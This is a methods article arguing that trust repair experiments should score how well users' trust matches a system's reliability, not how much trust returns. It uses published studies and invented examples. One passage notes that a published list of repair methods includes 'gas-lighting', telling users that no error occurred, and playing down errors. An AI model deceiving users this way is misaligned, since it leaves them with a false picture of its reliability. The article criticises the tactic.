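# Measuring calibration rather than trust level in trust repair experiments

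## How trust repair is scored, and what the score leaves out

Trust repair is anything a machine says or does to regain a user's trust after a failure. For example, a delivery robot might apologise for dropping a package, or a navigation program might explain that it sent a driver the wrong way because its map was out of date. Researchers borrowed the idea from work on how people regain each other's trust. Pak and Rovira (2023) date the research on machines to about 2015 and describe a surge of studies since then in *A theoretical model to explain mixed effects of trust repair strategies*. Most repair messages take one of four forms, which Esterwood and Robert (2022) set out in *A Literature Review of Trust Repair in HRI* (human–robot interaction). An apology expresses remorse and admits fault, a denial rejects the blame and points to an outside cause, an explanation gives the reasons for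 the failure, and a promise states good intentions about the next attempt.

Trust, reliance and reliability are easily confused, and the dispute about trust repair depends on distinguishing them. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), the source of most of the field's vocabulary, defines trust as a person's attitude that an agent will help achieve their goals when the situation is uncertain and leaves them vulnerable. Researchers usually measure it by questionnaire. Reliance is what the person does, such as following the system's advice, handing it a task or leaving it switched on. Trust influences reliance but doesn't determine it, since an operator may trust an autopilot and still lack the time to engage it. Reliability is how often the system is right on a stated set of tasks over a stated period, which can't be measured by asking users how they feel.

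### The usual experiment

In a typical trust repair experiment, participants work with a robot or program and rate their trust in it. The system then fails in a way the experimenters have scripted, so that every participant sees the same failure, and trust drops. Participants next receive a repair message. Finally, they rate their trust again or choose whether to keep using the system, and the experimenters count the repair as a success if trust has risen.

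Where a study has ratings from all three moments, it can report a recovery score, the share of lost trust that came back:

recovery = (trust after repair − trust after failure) ÷ (trust before failure − trust after failure)

Pak and Rovira point out that most studies measure trust only after the repair and compare several messages with each other, which ranks the messages but doesn't measure their absolute effects. Mangalindan, Kandikonda and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery*, let people choose between sending a robot out on its own and steering it by hand, and fitted a statistical model of how their trust moved from state to state. Long explanations did most to restore trust after a failure, and denial did most to prevent its loss. Whether denial is a good policy depends on whether people should have lowered their trust, and a failed delivery gives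 them at least some reason to. A score based only on trust level leaves this out and makes denial look good.

*Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (Naderi, Shojaei and colleagues, 2025) shows the full calculation in a study of a construction robot. The researchers recruited 30 students at Virginia Tech to work with a four-legged robot with an arm, a small screen and a speaker. In one task the robot fetched foam bricks for a wall, and in the other it went to the storage area and reported how many bricks remained. In both tasks the robot first succeeded and showed a glad face, then failed, and then showed a sad face, apologised and asked for a second chance. After each event the participants filled in a 14-item trust questionnaire and gave an overall trust rating.

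In the delivery task, mean trust was 76.5 out of 100 after the success, 57.0 after the failure and 65.6 after the apology. The failure lowered trust by 19.5 points and the apology restored 8.6 of them, or 44%, which Naderi and colleagues report as trust repair. In the counting task, the ratings were 74.2, 54.1 and 61.8, so the apology restored 7.7 of the 20.1 points lost, or 38%.

That calculation uses only trust ratings. It doesn't include the robot's success rate, so the score would be 44% whether the robot's next hundred deliveries all succeeded or all failed. The experiment also couldn't have provided a useful estimate of the success rate. By the time of the first apology, a participant had seen the robot succeed once and fail once, and an exact 95% confidence interval for one success in two attempts runs from about 1% to about 99%.

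The measured recovery also depends on the starting point. Participants first rated their trust at 65.3, after reading a short document about the robot's abilities but before seeing it do anything. Trust was 8.3 points below that rating after the delivery failure and rose 8.6 points after the apology, a recovery of about 104%. The recovery is 44% if the starting point is instead the rating participants gave after seeing the robot succeed once. I see no way to choose between these starting points without asking how good the robot was.

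All 30 participants received the apology, so the experiment can't show how much trust would have returned without one. *When Robots Say No* (Webb, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gives some idea. In a firefighting game, 38 people searched a burning building with a robot teammate that, halfway through, declined to help for 30 seconds. Half the players read only that the robot was busy, while the other half read that it first had to help someone evacuate. On a ten-point scale, trust among players given the explanation fell from 7.95 to 4.74 and returned to 7.89 by the end, a recovery of 98%. Among the others it fell from 8.11 to 4.26 and rose to 6.21, so about half the lost trust (51%) returned without an explanation, while the robot went on helping. The game after the refusal was identical for both groups, so they finished with different levels of trust in a robot that had behaved the same way.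 Webb and colleagues note that a "good enough" level of trust may be a more realistic aim than full restoration and may avoid the risks of overtrust, but they still measure recovery by the distance from the earlier rating.

In the construction study, Naderi and colleagues grouped the questionnaire items into warmth, competence and autonomy. Warmth recovered most, returning to the high 70s after the delivery apology, which is unsurprising because the apology consisted of a sad face and a polite sentence. But competence, which includes "reliable" and "predictable", also rose, from the low 50s to the low 60s, although the robot had carried out no task in between. The questionnaire worded its options as frequencies, with "agree" standing for 61 to 80% of the time, so people had raised their estimate of how often the robot would perform well after hearing only an apology. This may be reasonable,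 since an apology suggests that the robot can detect its own mistakes, and a machine that can do that may make fewer. In this experiment, however, the robot then repeated the sequence on the other task and failed again.

Participants' willingness to continue followed the robot's record more closely than their trust ratings did. After one failure, 90% would have given the robot another chance at a similar task, and after two failures, 63% would have. The mean trust rating after the second apology was less than four points below the rating after the first. The percentage of yes answers and the mean rating are different measures, so the comparison is limited, but it suggests that trust ratings can change little while fewer people are willing to continue with the robot.

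### One score for opposite results

A constructed example makes the objection plain. The figures are invented.

Suppose an advice program is right 80% of the time, and its users estimate its accuracy at 78%. A fault then reduces its accuracy to 50%, and the users see the errors and lower their estimate to 52%. The program apologises, and the estimate rises to 76%, although nobody has fixed the fault and accuracy is still 50%. The estimate has regained 24 of the 26 points it lost, so the recovery score is 92%, higher than most published repairs could achieve. But the error in the users' estimate has grown from 2 points before the apology to 26 points after it.

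In another case, the users give the same answers, but the program's errors are a short run of bad luck and its accuracy over the whole period remains 80%. The fall to 52% is then an overreaction, and the apology corrects nearly all of it.

| | Before the failure | After the failure | After the apology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users' estimate of accuracy | 78% | 52% | 76% |
| Accuracy if the fault lasts | 80% | 50% | 50% |
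| Error in the estimate | 2 points | 2 points | 26 points |
| Accuracy if the fault was bad luck | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Error in the estimate | 2 points | 28 points | 4 points |

The recovery score is 92% in both cases, because it uses only the first row. It can also be lower for users who judge better. If the fault lasts and users ignore the apology and keep their estimate at 52%, their recovery score is zero even though their judgement is nearly perfect.

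Recovery scores measure only how a message affects an attitude, which is reasonable in psychology. The effect is worth knowing because people do overreact to failures, as in the second case in the table, and a message that corrects the overreaction helps them. But calling a message "effective" or "successful" implies that designers should use it. A designer who reads that an apology restored 92% of trust will want to add the apology, but should repair the broken program first.

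The example simplifies the measurement by having users state their trust as a percentage of right answers. Trust questionnaires rarely do this, and a rating of 65.6 has no obvious equivalent in deliveries made. Formulas for comparing trust with performance exist, but they require questions that measure trust on the same scale as performance.

### Trust that fits the system

The idea that trust should match what a system can do is much older than the experiments on robot apologies. Lee and See, writing about automation in cockpits, on ships and in factories, started with two errors described by Parasuraman and Riley, misuse and disuse. Misuse is relying on automation when it should not be relied on. When the navigation system of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* malfunctioned, the crew failed to step in, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Disuse is rejecting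 automation that would have helped, as operators in some paper mills did with automated controllers. If more trust is always treated as better, only disuse counts as a problem.

Lee and See use three properties to describe the fit between trust and the capability of automation. One is calibration, which is how closely the two match. Their diagram plots trust against capability, with calibrated trust along the diagonal, overtrust above it and distrust below. A recovery score measures changes in trust, the vertical axis, but not capability, the horizontal axis.

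Resolution is how far trust changes when capability changes. In the constructed example with the lasting fault, accuracy dropped by 30 points. Before the apology, users' estimate of accuracy had dropped by 26 points, which is good resolution. After the apology, their estimate was only 2 points below where it started, so their trust barely reflected the loss of accuracy. An apology that works equally well for good and bad systems will always have this effect, and an experiment with only one level of reliability cannot detect it.

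Specificity describes what a person's trust attaches to. Someone with high functional specificity might let the construction robot carry bricks but still check its counts, while someone with low functional specificity would form one opinion of the robot and apply it to everything. Temporal specificity is the degree to which trust follows a system's moment-to-moment fluctuations rather than only its long-run record. A single failure tests this because the user has to work out whether the fault is temporary or lasting. A good explanation, such as "my camera fails in direct sunlight", could help with that by telling the user when to be careful, but "I'm sorry" could not.

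High trust is not suspect in itself. Lee and See cite an experiment by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman that measured people's complacency (a general tendency to trust automation). When the automation's reliability was constant, people who scored high for complacency detected 53.4% of its failures, while low scorers detected 18.7%. Lee and See tentatively suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to what the system can do. If so, the level of someone's trust is a poor guide to whether they will misuse a machine, which counts against scoring either higher or lower trust as better.

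### Repair for trust that is too low

Trust repair research did take up this idea, at least in its theory. *Towards a Theory of Longitudinal Trust Calibration in Human–Robot Teams* (de Visser, Peeters and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes repair, which reduces undertrust, from dampening, which reduces overtrust. A robot can dampen trust by warning that it may do badly under present conditions, expressing low confidence, or showing its user a history of its performance. A diagram in *Mutually Adaptive Trust Calibration in Human-AI Teams* (de Visser, Momen and colleagues, 2023) shows repair as an arrow pointing up towards the diagonal line of calibrated trust, and dampening as an arrow pointing down towards it.

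Under this scheme, deciding whether a situation calls for repair requires comparing users' trust with the system's trustworthiness, which includes honesty and goodwill as well as reliability. The 2020 paper states explicitly that the mismatch can run either way, because a robot may get lucky and perform unusually well, or it may fail and do substantially worse than it normally would. Only the second case justifies an apology. If the failure was typical of the robot, a user who trusts it less has learned something true. In the constructed example with the lasting fault, users estimated the robot's accuracy at 52% after the failure, when it was actually 50%. They were, if anything, slightly too trusting, so the scheme would prescribe a little dampening of trust.

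Trust repair experiments usually treat the fall in trust as harm and the earlier level as correct, without checking whether that level was warranted. This may well be right when an otherwise dependable machine makes a scripted error, but the experimenters should then be able to say how dependable the machine is. The construction study had no such figure.

The scheme is not entirely consistent either. De Visser and colleagues list fifteen methods of repair, among them playing down the severity of an error and "gas-lighting", which they define as stating that no error occurred. If an error did occur, a user who accepts that statement has a less accurate picture of the robot than before. They also propose, for others to test, that repair will increase trust if it is well timed and in proportion to the violation. Under the paper's own definition of calibration, the outcome should be a smaller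 gap between perceived and actual trustworthiness, rather than more trust. Because they deliberately leave open how to measure trust, an experimenter could follow the proposition exactly and end up with a recovery score.

Pak and Rovira offer a reason why the slide comes so easily. They treat trust repair as persuasion, an attempt to change someone's attitude with a message, and apply a standard theory of persuasion. In that theory, people may be persuaded by a message's content, if it has any and they have attention to spare, or by its tone. An apology typically expresses remorse and gives no substantive information about the error. Pak and Rovira predict that trust regained through such an apology will be short-lived, while trust regained through an informative explanation should last. Either counts as successful persuasion if the attitude changes, but only the explanation helps the user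 judge the system, provided it is true.

### What repair studies record

Esterwood and Robert's review of trust repair by robots lists no outcome category for the match between trust and reliability. They searched for studies of physical robots that reported the effect of at least one repair on human participants, screened 566 results and kept 22. Nineteen of the 22 recorded trust, which in the review includes trust-related behaviour such as compliance. Seven recorded acceptance, for example whether people found the robot useful. Three recorded how humanlike the robot seemed, and two recorded performance, which covers completion time and reliability as well as how well the person or team did. Some studies recorded more than one of these outcomes. Some may also have collected the data needed to compare trust with reliability under another heading, but the field evidently did not set out to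 report that comparison.

The pattern is similar beyond physical robots. *AI Apology* (2024), a critical review of apologies by AI systems, found that trust recovery was the most common motive for the research and the outcome researchers evaluated most often.

Even by the experiments' own measures, the results are mixed. The review counted three studies in which apologies, the most common strategy, repaired trust, two in which they did not, and one in which they damaged it. Denials and promises each repaired trust in one study and failed to in another. Explanations repaired it in one study and failed to in five. Esterwood and Robert suggest that the cause may lie in differences between the experiments, such as the timing of the message, the severity of the failure and whether participants had any doubt about what went wrong. Esterwood later led a meta-analysis of 22 studies that included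 a group with no repair, which the construction experiment lacked. In *Study finds robots struggle to repair broken human trust*, a University of Michigan news report, Hindi (2025) describes a similar conclusion from the meta-analysis, that regaining trust is hard and apologies do not always restore it.

Differences in the robots' reliability might explain part of the disagreement, but we can't tell from the counts. If participants in some experiments had good reason to expect the robot to fail again, an apology should not have restored their trust. In the two studies where apologies did not repair trust, participants may have judged the robot correctly. In the three where apologies worked, participants may have recovered from an overreaction or been talked out of a sound conclusion. To judge whether the outcome of each of the six studies was good or bad, we would need to know how reliable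 the robot was after the apology and how reliable participants then believed it to be.

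## Comparing stated trust with reliability

Many trust questionnaires ask people how far they agree with statements such as "the system is dependable", on a scale from 1 to 7. Converting the answers to percentages and comparing them with the system's accuracy means little, because users weren't asked how often the system is right. Suppose a user's average answer is 5 and the system is right 70% of the time. Dividing 5 by 7 gives 71%, which would suggest a slight overestimate. Because the scale starts at 1, an answer of 5 is also four of the six steps from bottom to top, or 67%, which would suggest a slight underestimate. The step from 4 to 5 also may not stand for the same change in trust as the step from 6 to 7.

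Ratings out of 100, such as those for the construction robot, have the same problem. Questionnaires also mix opinions about several things. *Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems* (Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller, 2023), a survey of 96 studies, describes an experiment by Esterwood and Robert in which repair messages generally left people's view of a robot's abilities unchanged but raised their view of its goodwill and integrity. In such a case, the total trust score can rise even though nobody expects the robot to make fewer errors. Wischnewski and her co-authors conclude that trust and capability cannot be compared directly, because they lie on different scales and researchers can observe neither one directly.

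To get around this, researchers can ask users to estimate the system's accuracy, either overall or answer by answer, and compare the estimates with the actual results. Or they can keep the questionnaire and test whether people trust more reliable systems more, instead of calculating the difference between trust and reliability.

### Estimates of accuracy

The simplest question to ask users is "How many of the system's next ten answers do you expect to be right?" An answer of eight is an estimate of 80%, which can be compared directly with the percentage of answers the system gets right.

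Whether a user's estimate of accuracy measures trust depends on the definition of trust. *Multi-device trust transfer* cites Gambetta's definition of trust as the subjective probability that another agent will perform a particular action. On that definition, the user's estimate is their trust. Lee and See define trust as an attitude, and an estimate of accuracy covers only part of that attitude. *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters* (2026) uses estimated accuracy as an indirect measure of trust.

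In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (explainable AI), Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) collected both kinds of answer. They showed 418 people in the UK a program's assessments of 15 skin lesions and asked them to rate their trust in each prediction, its trustworthiness and its accuracy. The researchers paid a bonus for good accuracy estimates, which gave people a reason to think about the question without rewarding high or low trust. Participants found it hard to distinguish between the three ratings. Perhaps expected accuracy is most of what people mean by trust in a program like this, or perhaps they gave similar answers because the three questions looked similar.

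Once users have given estimates, the comparison takes one line for each user:

signed gap = estimated accuracy − actual accuracy

The gap is positive when a user overestimates the system and negative when the user underestimates it. *CRiDiT* (2026), which describes software for studying trust calibration during AI use, counts users as well calibrated if their gap in either direction is no larger than a threshold. The designers set the threshold lower where mistakes are more dangerous. A user who overestimates a system by 8 points is well calibrated under a 10-point threshold but over-trusting under a 5-point one, so researchers should choose the threshold before they see the data.

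*Cognitive transparency and trust calibration in explainable AI systems* acknowledges that assessing calibration directly requires independent evidence of system performance. The study had no such evidence, so it asked users whether their trust matched what the system could do. Self-assessment is unlikely to reveal over-trust, since people who overestimate a system usually think their estimate is correct.

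### How a group average can mislead

Suppose a system is right 70% of the time. Half its users think it is right 100% of the time and the other half think 40%. The average estimate is exactly 70%, so the mean signed gap is zero, although every user is wrong by 30 points. The solution is to ignore the signs before averaging:

mean absolute gap = average size of the users' gaps, whether positive or negative

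This comes to 30 points, which describes the users much better.

The difference matters when researchers evaluate a repair. If an apology raises the lower group's estimate from 40% to 70% and doesn't affect the others, it has corrected half the users. The mean absolute gap falls from 30 points to 15, but the mean signed gap grows from 0 to 15, which could be mistaken for over-trust caused by the apology. If the apology instead raises the lower group's estimate to 100%, half the users go from underestimating the system to overestimating it. The mean signed gap grows to 30, but the mean absolute gap stays at 30, which could be mistaken for no effect. Researchers therefore need both figures, and preferably a plot of every user's gap before and after the repair.

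The mean absolute gap also can't be expected to reach zero. If users each see ten answers from the 70% system and report exactly the share that were right, their estimates will miss the true figure by about 11 points on average, because some will see nine right answers and others five. A mean absolute gap of 11 points after ten answers is therefore not evidence of bad judgement. Experimenters can avoid mistaking this sampling error for bad judgement by comparing the apology group with a group that saw the same number of answers but received no apology.

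### Over-trust in a drone simulator

*Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration* (Okamura and Yamada, 2020) compares the probability that an automated agent will succeed at a task (P_auto) with the user's estimate of that probability (P_trust). Over-trust occurs when P_trust is greater than P_auto, and under-trust when it is smaller.

Okamura and Yamada then decided that P_trust was too difficult to measure, and changed the definition to one they could apply by watching users. The new definition adds P_man, the user's own probability of success at the task, and the user's estimate of P_man. A user over-trusts the agent if they believe it is better at the task than they are when it is actually worse. Okamura and Yamada infer this belief from whether the user hands over the task, since someone who does so presumably thinks the agent will do it better.

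Some cases count as over-trust under only one of the two definitions. Take an agent that succeeds half the time and a user who would succeed 75% of the time. If the user estimates the agent's success rate at 70% and their own at 75%, they will do the task themselves. They overestimate the agent by 20 points, but the revised definition doesn't count this as over-trust. Another user might estimate the agent's success rate correctly, at 50%, but underrate their own at 45%, and so hand over the task. The revised definition counts that as over-trust, although the user is wrong only about their own ability. This makes sense if the aim is to prevent bad decisions, but it no longer measures whether people have an accurate view of the agent.

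Okamura and Yamada tested the method with an online drone simulator. At each checkpoint on a route, participants chose between the drone's automatic check for potholes and inspecting a photograph themselves. The automatic check was right 90% of the time in good weather. After six checkpoints a thunderstorm began, and the automatic check's reliability fell to 50%, while people who inspected the photographs were right about 86% of the time. An indicator on the screen showed the drop in reliability.

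The analysis covered 116 people, of whom 28 received no warning beyond the indicator and the weather itself. Those 28 inspected 15% of the photographs themselves before the storm and 22% during it, a difference that was not statistically significant. Another group saw the message "This choice might not be a good idea" when the method detected over-trust. Their share of manual inspections rose from 17% to 63%.

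The first group's failure to react is striking because they had the information they needed, but it is less clear what they believed. The automatic check took about 10 seconds and a manual one about 15, and participants had a time limit, so some may have known that the drone was doing badly and used it anyway. Okamura and Yamada reply that people who received warnings did switch, despite the extra time. But a message calling a choice a bad idea is close to an instruction, and people could follow it without changing their estimate of the drone's reliability. Asking a few participants how many of the next ten checks the drone would get right could have shown what they believed.

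*Trust Calibration and Trust Respect* (Perkins, Rezaei Khavas and Robinette, 2021) applies the original definition to a search-and-rescue game but records only whether each player accepts or discards the robot's findings. A player who is 55% sure of the robot and one who is 95% sure both count as accepting. Choices like these measure reliance, and judging them properly requires knowing whether the machine was right each time.

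### A probability for each answer

An overall estimate of accuracy can't show whether users know which answers to believe. For that, researchers can ask for a probability on every trial, such as "How likely is it that this label is correct?", and score the replies as they would score weather forecasts. The usual method is the Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier. The outcome counts as 1 if the system was right and 0 if it was wrong, and the score is

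Brier score = average of (stated probability − outcome)²

A perfect score is 0, and someone who answers 50% every time scores 0.25.

The score splits into three parts, which are more informative than the total. To calculate them, researchers sort the trials by the probability the user stated, so that all the 90% answers are together, and work out how often the system was right in each group. Then

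Brier score = calibration − resolution + uncertainty

where, averaging over all trials,

calibration = average of (stated probability − share right in that group)²

resolution = average of (share right in that group − overall share right)²

uncertainty = overall share right × (1 − overall share right)

The calibration part measures miscalibration, so lower is better. Resolution is higher when the user's answers separate the system's right answers from its wrong ones. Lee and See define resolution more broadly, as how far trust changes when capability changes. The uncertainty part depends only on the system.

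An invented example shows what the split adds. A system is right on 70 of 100 trials. Anna puts its chance of being right at 70% every time. Ben says 90% on 60 trials, where the system is right 54 times, and 40% on the other 40, where it is right 16 times. After the system apologises for its errors, Ben stops checking and says 90% every time, although the system is still right 70% of the time.

| | Anna | Ben before the apology | Ben after the apology |
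|---|---|---|---|
| Average estimate | 70% | 70% | 90% |
| Calibration (lower is better) | 0 | 0 | 0.04 |
| Resolution (higher is better) | 0 | 0.06 | 0 |
| Uncertainty | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.25 |

Anna and Ben both start with a signed gap of zero, but only Ben knows when to be careful. The apology harms his estimates more by reducing their resolution (0.06) than by worsening their calibration (0.04). An experimenter who looked only at average estimates would notice the 20-point overestimate but miss the larger loss in resolution.

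Total Brier scores can be misleading when a system's reliability changes. Someone who knows that a system is right 95% of the time, and says so on every trial, scores about 0.05. If the system's accuracy drops to 50% and the person immediately switches to saying 50%, their score worsens to 0.25, although their judgement is as good as before. The increase comes entirely from the uncertainty component of the score. To compare judgement before and after a failure, experimenters should use the calibration and resolution components separately. They also need plenty of trials, because three or four answers at 90% confidence are too few to estimate reliably how often the system is right when the user feels that sure.

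### Trial-by-trial ratings of an image classifier

Ingram, Moreton and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrating Trust Toward an Autonomous Image Classifier*, collected ratings of nearly this kind. They recruited 74 people, mostly university students, to work through 160 images with a program that labelled what each image contained. The researchers chose the images so that half the labels were right, and they cropped and blurred half the images to make the labels harder to check. For each image, participants used two sliders, both from 0 to 100%, to rate how accurately the label described the image and how much they trusted the classifier. They could then keep the label or replace it.

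| Label and image | Rated accuracy of the label | Trust in the classifier | Labels kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, clear image | 92% | 72% | 87% |
| Right, unclear image | 59% | 51% | 60% |
| Wrong, unclear image | 34% | 36% | 31% |
| Wrong, clear image | 10% | 24% | 7% |

The average accuracy rating across the four rows is 49%, almost exactly the classifier's true accuracy of 50%. The individual rows show that participants could usually tell right labels from wrong ones, and that blurring made this much harder. The average doesn't show this, because people who moved the slider to the middle every time would have produced a similar average.

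The accuracy ratings are not quite probabilities, because a label can be partly right. For example, the classifier labelled one rowboat a speedboat, and most people replaced the label but still gave fairly high trust ratings. If we treat the ratings as probabilities anyway, someone who gave the average accuracy rating in each row would have a Brier score of about 0.08. The same calculation with the trust ratings gives about 0.13. The participants' scores must have been worse on average, because their ratings varied around these means. Still, the comparison suggests that asking about the label measures people's judgement of it better than asking about trust does.

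Ingram and colleagues also tested whether displaying the classifier's confidence in its labels would "improve" trust, by which they meant raise it. Average trust was 45% without the display and between 45% and 47% with the three versions they tried, and the differences were not significant. A display that raised average trust to 70% for a classifier that is right half the time would have confirmed their hypothesis but given people a less accurate view of the system.

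### Testing whether trust follows reliability

Studies that use ordinary trust questionnaires can vary the system's reliability and check whether the ratings change with it. Wischnewski and her co-authors found that this was the most common approach. They started with over 1,000 papers and kept those that defined the system's ability and matched it with people's trust in some way, which excluded studies that only compared trust with and without an explanation. Studies did not have to vary the system's ability to be included, and several trust repair experiments met the criteria.

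In one of the studies, Chen and colleagues gave people systems that were 60%, 70%, 80% or 90% reliable. If trust ratings rise with reliability, researchers often describe people's trust as calibrated. Wischnewski and colleagues object that this is only a relative measure. People could rank the four systems correctly and still overestimate all of them. They could also overestimate the worst system and underestimate the best, a pattern that some of the surveyed studies found.

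The objection is especially serious for trust repair. Suppose users rate a reliable system 5.5 out of 7 and an unreliable one 4, and an apology adds a point to both. The ratings become 6.5 and 5, still 1.5 points apart. A test of whether people distinguish the two systems gives the same result with and without the apology, even though the apology has increased people's trust in the unreliable system.

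Other studies in the survey calculated the correlation between trust and capability. This uses more of the data, but the correlation can be perfect even when the estimates are wrong. If users estimate the accuracy of Chen's four systems at 70%, 80%, 90% and 100%, each estimate is 10 points too high, but the correlation is still 1. Merritt and colleagues measured how much trust changed with reliability, and warned that people whose trust changes a lot may be overreacting.

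Eighteen papers compared people's behaviour with an ideal, such as the number of images they ought to have delegated to an automated aid. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) describes a typical test as varying a tool's trustworthiness and measuring how much people rely on it. It also notes that researchers measure calibrated trust and appropriate reliance in largely the same way, although the concepts differ. Measuring behaviour avoids the problem of scales, but people may delegate simply to have less work.

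### Which reliability to compare with

All these measures require a figure for the system's reliability, and after a failure several figures are possible. Suppose a system gets 72 of its first 80 answers right, then develops a fault and gets 10 of the next 20 right. It apologises, and a user now estimates its accuracy at 80%. The gap between that estimate and the system's actual accuracy depends on the period over which accuracy is measured.

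| Period | Reliability | User's gap |
|---|---|---|
| All 100 answers so far | 82% | −2 points |
| The last 20 answers | 50% | +30 points |
| Future answers, if someone fixes the fault | 90% | −10 points |
| Future answers, if the fault remains | 50% | +30 points |

The whole record contains the most data, so it is the natural choice if the system hasn't changed. *Multi-device trust transfer* describes how people's trust should settle at a level that matches the system's ability as they repeat a task, but this assumes that the ability stays the same. After a fault, the whole record mixes the system's performance from before and after the fault, so the 82% average doesn't describe its reliability in either period.

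The last block is more relevant when the system has changed, but it is usually short. For example, 10 right answers out of 20 are consistent with a true accuracy of anywhere from about 27% to 73%.

Future performance is the best standard for judging a repair, because the user is deciding whether to rely on the system from now on. But users can't see future performance. If an engineer fixes a fault without telling anyone and accuracy rises to 90%, a user who still expects 50% has a 40-point gap through no fault of their own. It therefore helps to also report the gap between stated trust and the system's past record, which shows how well people used the evidence they had. The gap from future performance shows whether the repair left them with the right expectations.

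Experimenters are well placed to make this comparison because they script the system and can decide how reliable it will be after the apology. But they do have to decide, because if the experiment ends with the apology, there is no later performance to compare with stated trust.

People don't seem to use any one of these periods consistently. In one experiment that Wischnewski and colleagues summarise, people whose system dropped from perfect reliability to 80% judged it less reliable than people whose system had been at 80% all along. Their estimates should have been at least as high as the other group's, since their system's recent performance was the same and its whole record was better. Lee and Moray found that the events immediately before a rating affected trust most. Ingram and colleagues asked participants to base their trust ratings on the whole experiment, yet the average was 72%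 after a clearly right label and 24% after a clearly wrong one, which is 22 points above and 26 points below the classifier's overall accuracy of 50%. A single rating taken straight after an apology may likewise reflect the apology more than any settled view of the system, so experimenters should ask again after several more trials.

The type of error matters as well as the period. Ventura and colleagues compared people's ratings with the skin-lesion program's overall accuracy, which they had described to participants in advance, and with its performance on the 15 cases each participant saw. For those cases they calculated accuracy, precision (the share of flagged lesions that were melanoma), recall (the share of melanomas that the program flagged) and a score that combines precision and recall. A single trust rating can't match both precision and recall when the two differ. If a program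 had high precision but low recall, a patient would be right to take its alarms seriously but wrong to feel reassured when it flags nothing.

The researchers divided the cases into five sets that differed in difficulty for the program. The set a person saw explained much more of the variation in the gap between their rating and the program's accuracy than what the researchers had told them beforehand. Part of this may be arithmetic, since the program's accuracy differed between sets and the gaps would therefore differ even if everyone gave the same rating. Researchers who compare people's ratings with the performance they happened to see should publish the ratings as well as the gaps.

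A general-purpose AI system has no single reliability figure because its success rate depends heavily on the task. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures the length of task that a model can complete at a given success rate, where length is the time a skilled person would need. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR put this at 16 hours or more for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at a 50% success rate, and cautioned that its tasks can't reliably measure longer times. At an 80% success rate, the figure was about 3 hours, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026). A user who expects the model to succeed 80% of the time is about right for three-hour tasks but may be 30 points too high for sixteen-hour ones. Asking that user about "the next ten tasks" is useful only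 if the question specifies the kind of task and how long each would take a person.

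## Judging reliance by whether the advice was right

People's estimates of a system's accuracy show what they believe about it, but they can hold an accurate belief and still act badly on it, as some participants in the drone simulator may have done. To judge behaviour, researchers can record whether the advice was right in each decision, then compare how often people follow right advice and wrong advice.

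### How much people follow

The simplest measure of reliance is the agreement rate, the share of decisions in which a person's final answer matches the system's. It counts people as followers even if they would have given the same answer without advice. Many researchers therefore ask for a first answer, show the advice and then let the person reconsider. They can then calculate the switch rate, the share of initial disagreements in which the person adopts the system's answer. Neither rate depends on whether the advice was right. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies of people making decisions with AI advice and found each rate in eight of them.

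Where the answers are numbers, researchers can measure how far a person moves towards the advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

Suppose a worker counts 40 bricks in a pile, a robot reports 60, and the worker settles on 55. The worker has moved 15 of the 20 bricks toward the robot's count, so the weight given to the advice is 0.75, regardless of how many bricks the pile holds. The advice has cut the worker's error from 18 to 3 if the pile holds 58 bricks, but increased it from 2 to 13 if the pile holds 42.

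The best weight for the robot's count depends on how accurate the worker and the robot are. If their errors are independent and neither tends to count too high or too low, the best weight is the worker's error variance divided by the sum of the two variances. With standard errors of 10 bricks for the worker and 5 for the robot, that is 100 ÷ (100 + 25), or 0.8. If a fault raises the robot's standard error to 20, the best weight drops to 100 ÷ (100 + 400), or 0.2. Some experiments on apologies from AI advisers use weight of advice to measure the result, but a return to the old weight is desirable only if the adviser is as accurate as before.

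### Two messages with the same switch rate

An invented example shows how much these measures can miss. Users judge whether each of 100 hotel reviews is genuine or fake, with advice from a program. Without the advice they get 60 right, and the program gets 70 right. Both are right on 42 reviews and both are wrong on 12. They disagree on the other 46. The program is right on 28 of these and the users on 18.

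The program has recently made obvious errors, so users switch to its answer in only 10 of the 46 disagreements. One group then receives an apology, and another receives an explanation that the program does badly on long reviews. Both groups start switching in 20 of the 46 disagreements. The program's accuracy stays the same, and users always keep their answer when the program agrees with it.

| | Before any message | After the apology | After the explanation |
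|---|---|---|---|
| Switches to right advice (28 chances) | 7 | 12 | 16 |
| Switches to wrong advice (18 chances) | 3 | 8 | 4 |
| Agreement rate | 64% | 74% | 74% |
| Switch rate | 22% | 43% | 43% |
| Right final decisions out of 100 | 64 | 64 | 72 |

The apology and the explanation have the same effect on agreement rate and switch rate. But the apology leads to five more switches to right advice and five more to wrong advice, so users get the same number of reviews right as before. With the explanation, they get eight more right.

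### Over-reliance and under-reliance as rates

The usual way to bring in the quality of the advice is to calculate two rates:

over-reliance rate = wrong advice followed ÷ all wrong advice

under-reliance rate = right advice rejected ÷ all right advice

Before any message, the users follow wrong advice in 15 of 30 cases (50% over-reliance) and reject right advice in 21 of 70 (30% under-reliance). The apology raises over-reliance to 67% and lowers under-reliance to 23%. After the explanation, over-reliance is 53% and under-reliance is 17%.

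In 12 of the 15 cases behind the 50% over-reliance rate, the users had made the same mistake before they saw the advice. In only three did they switch from a right answer to a wrong one after seeing it. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) makes the general point that researchers can't infer reliance when a person's first answer already agrees with the advice, because the person may be following their own judgement.

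Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, therefore leave out the cases of agreement. They argue that it makes an ethical difference whether an AI system persuaded someone to make a mistake or the person would have made it alone. Their two measures cover the disagreements in which either the person or the system was right:

relative AI reliance = switches to right advice ÷ cases where the first answer was wrong and the advice right

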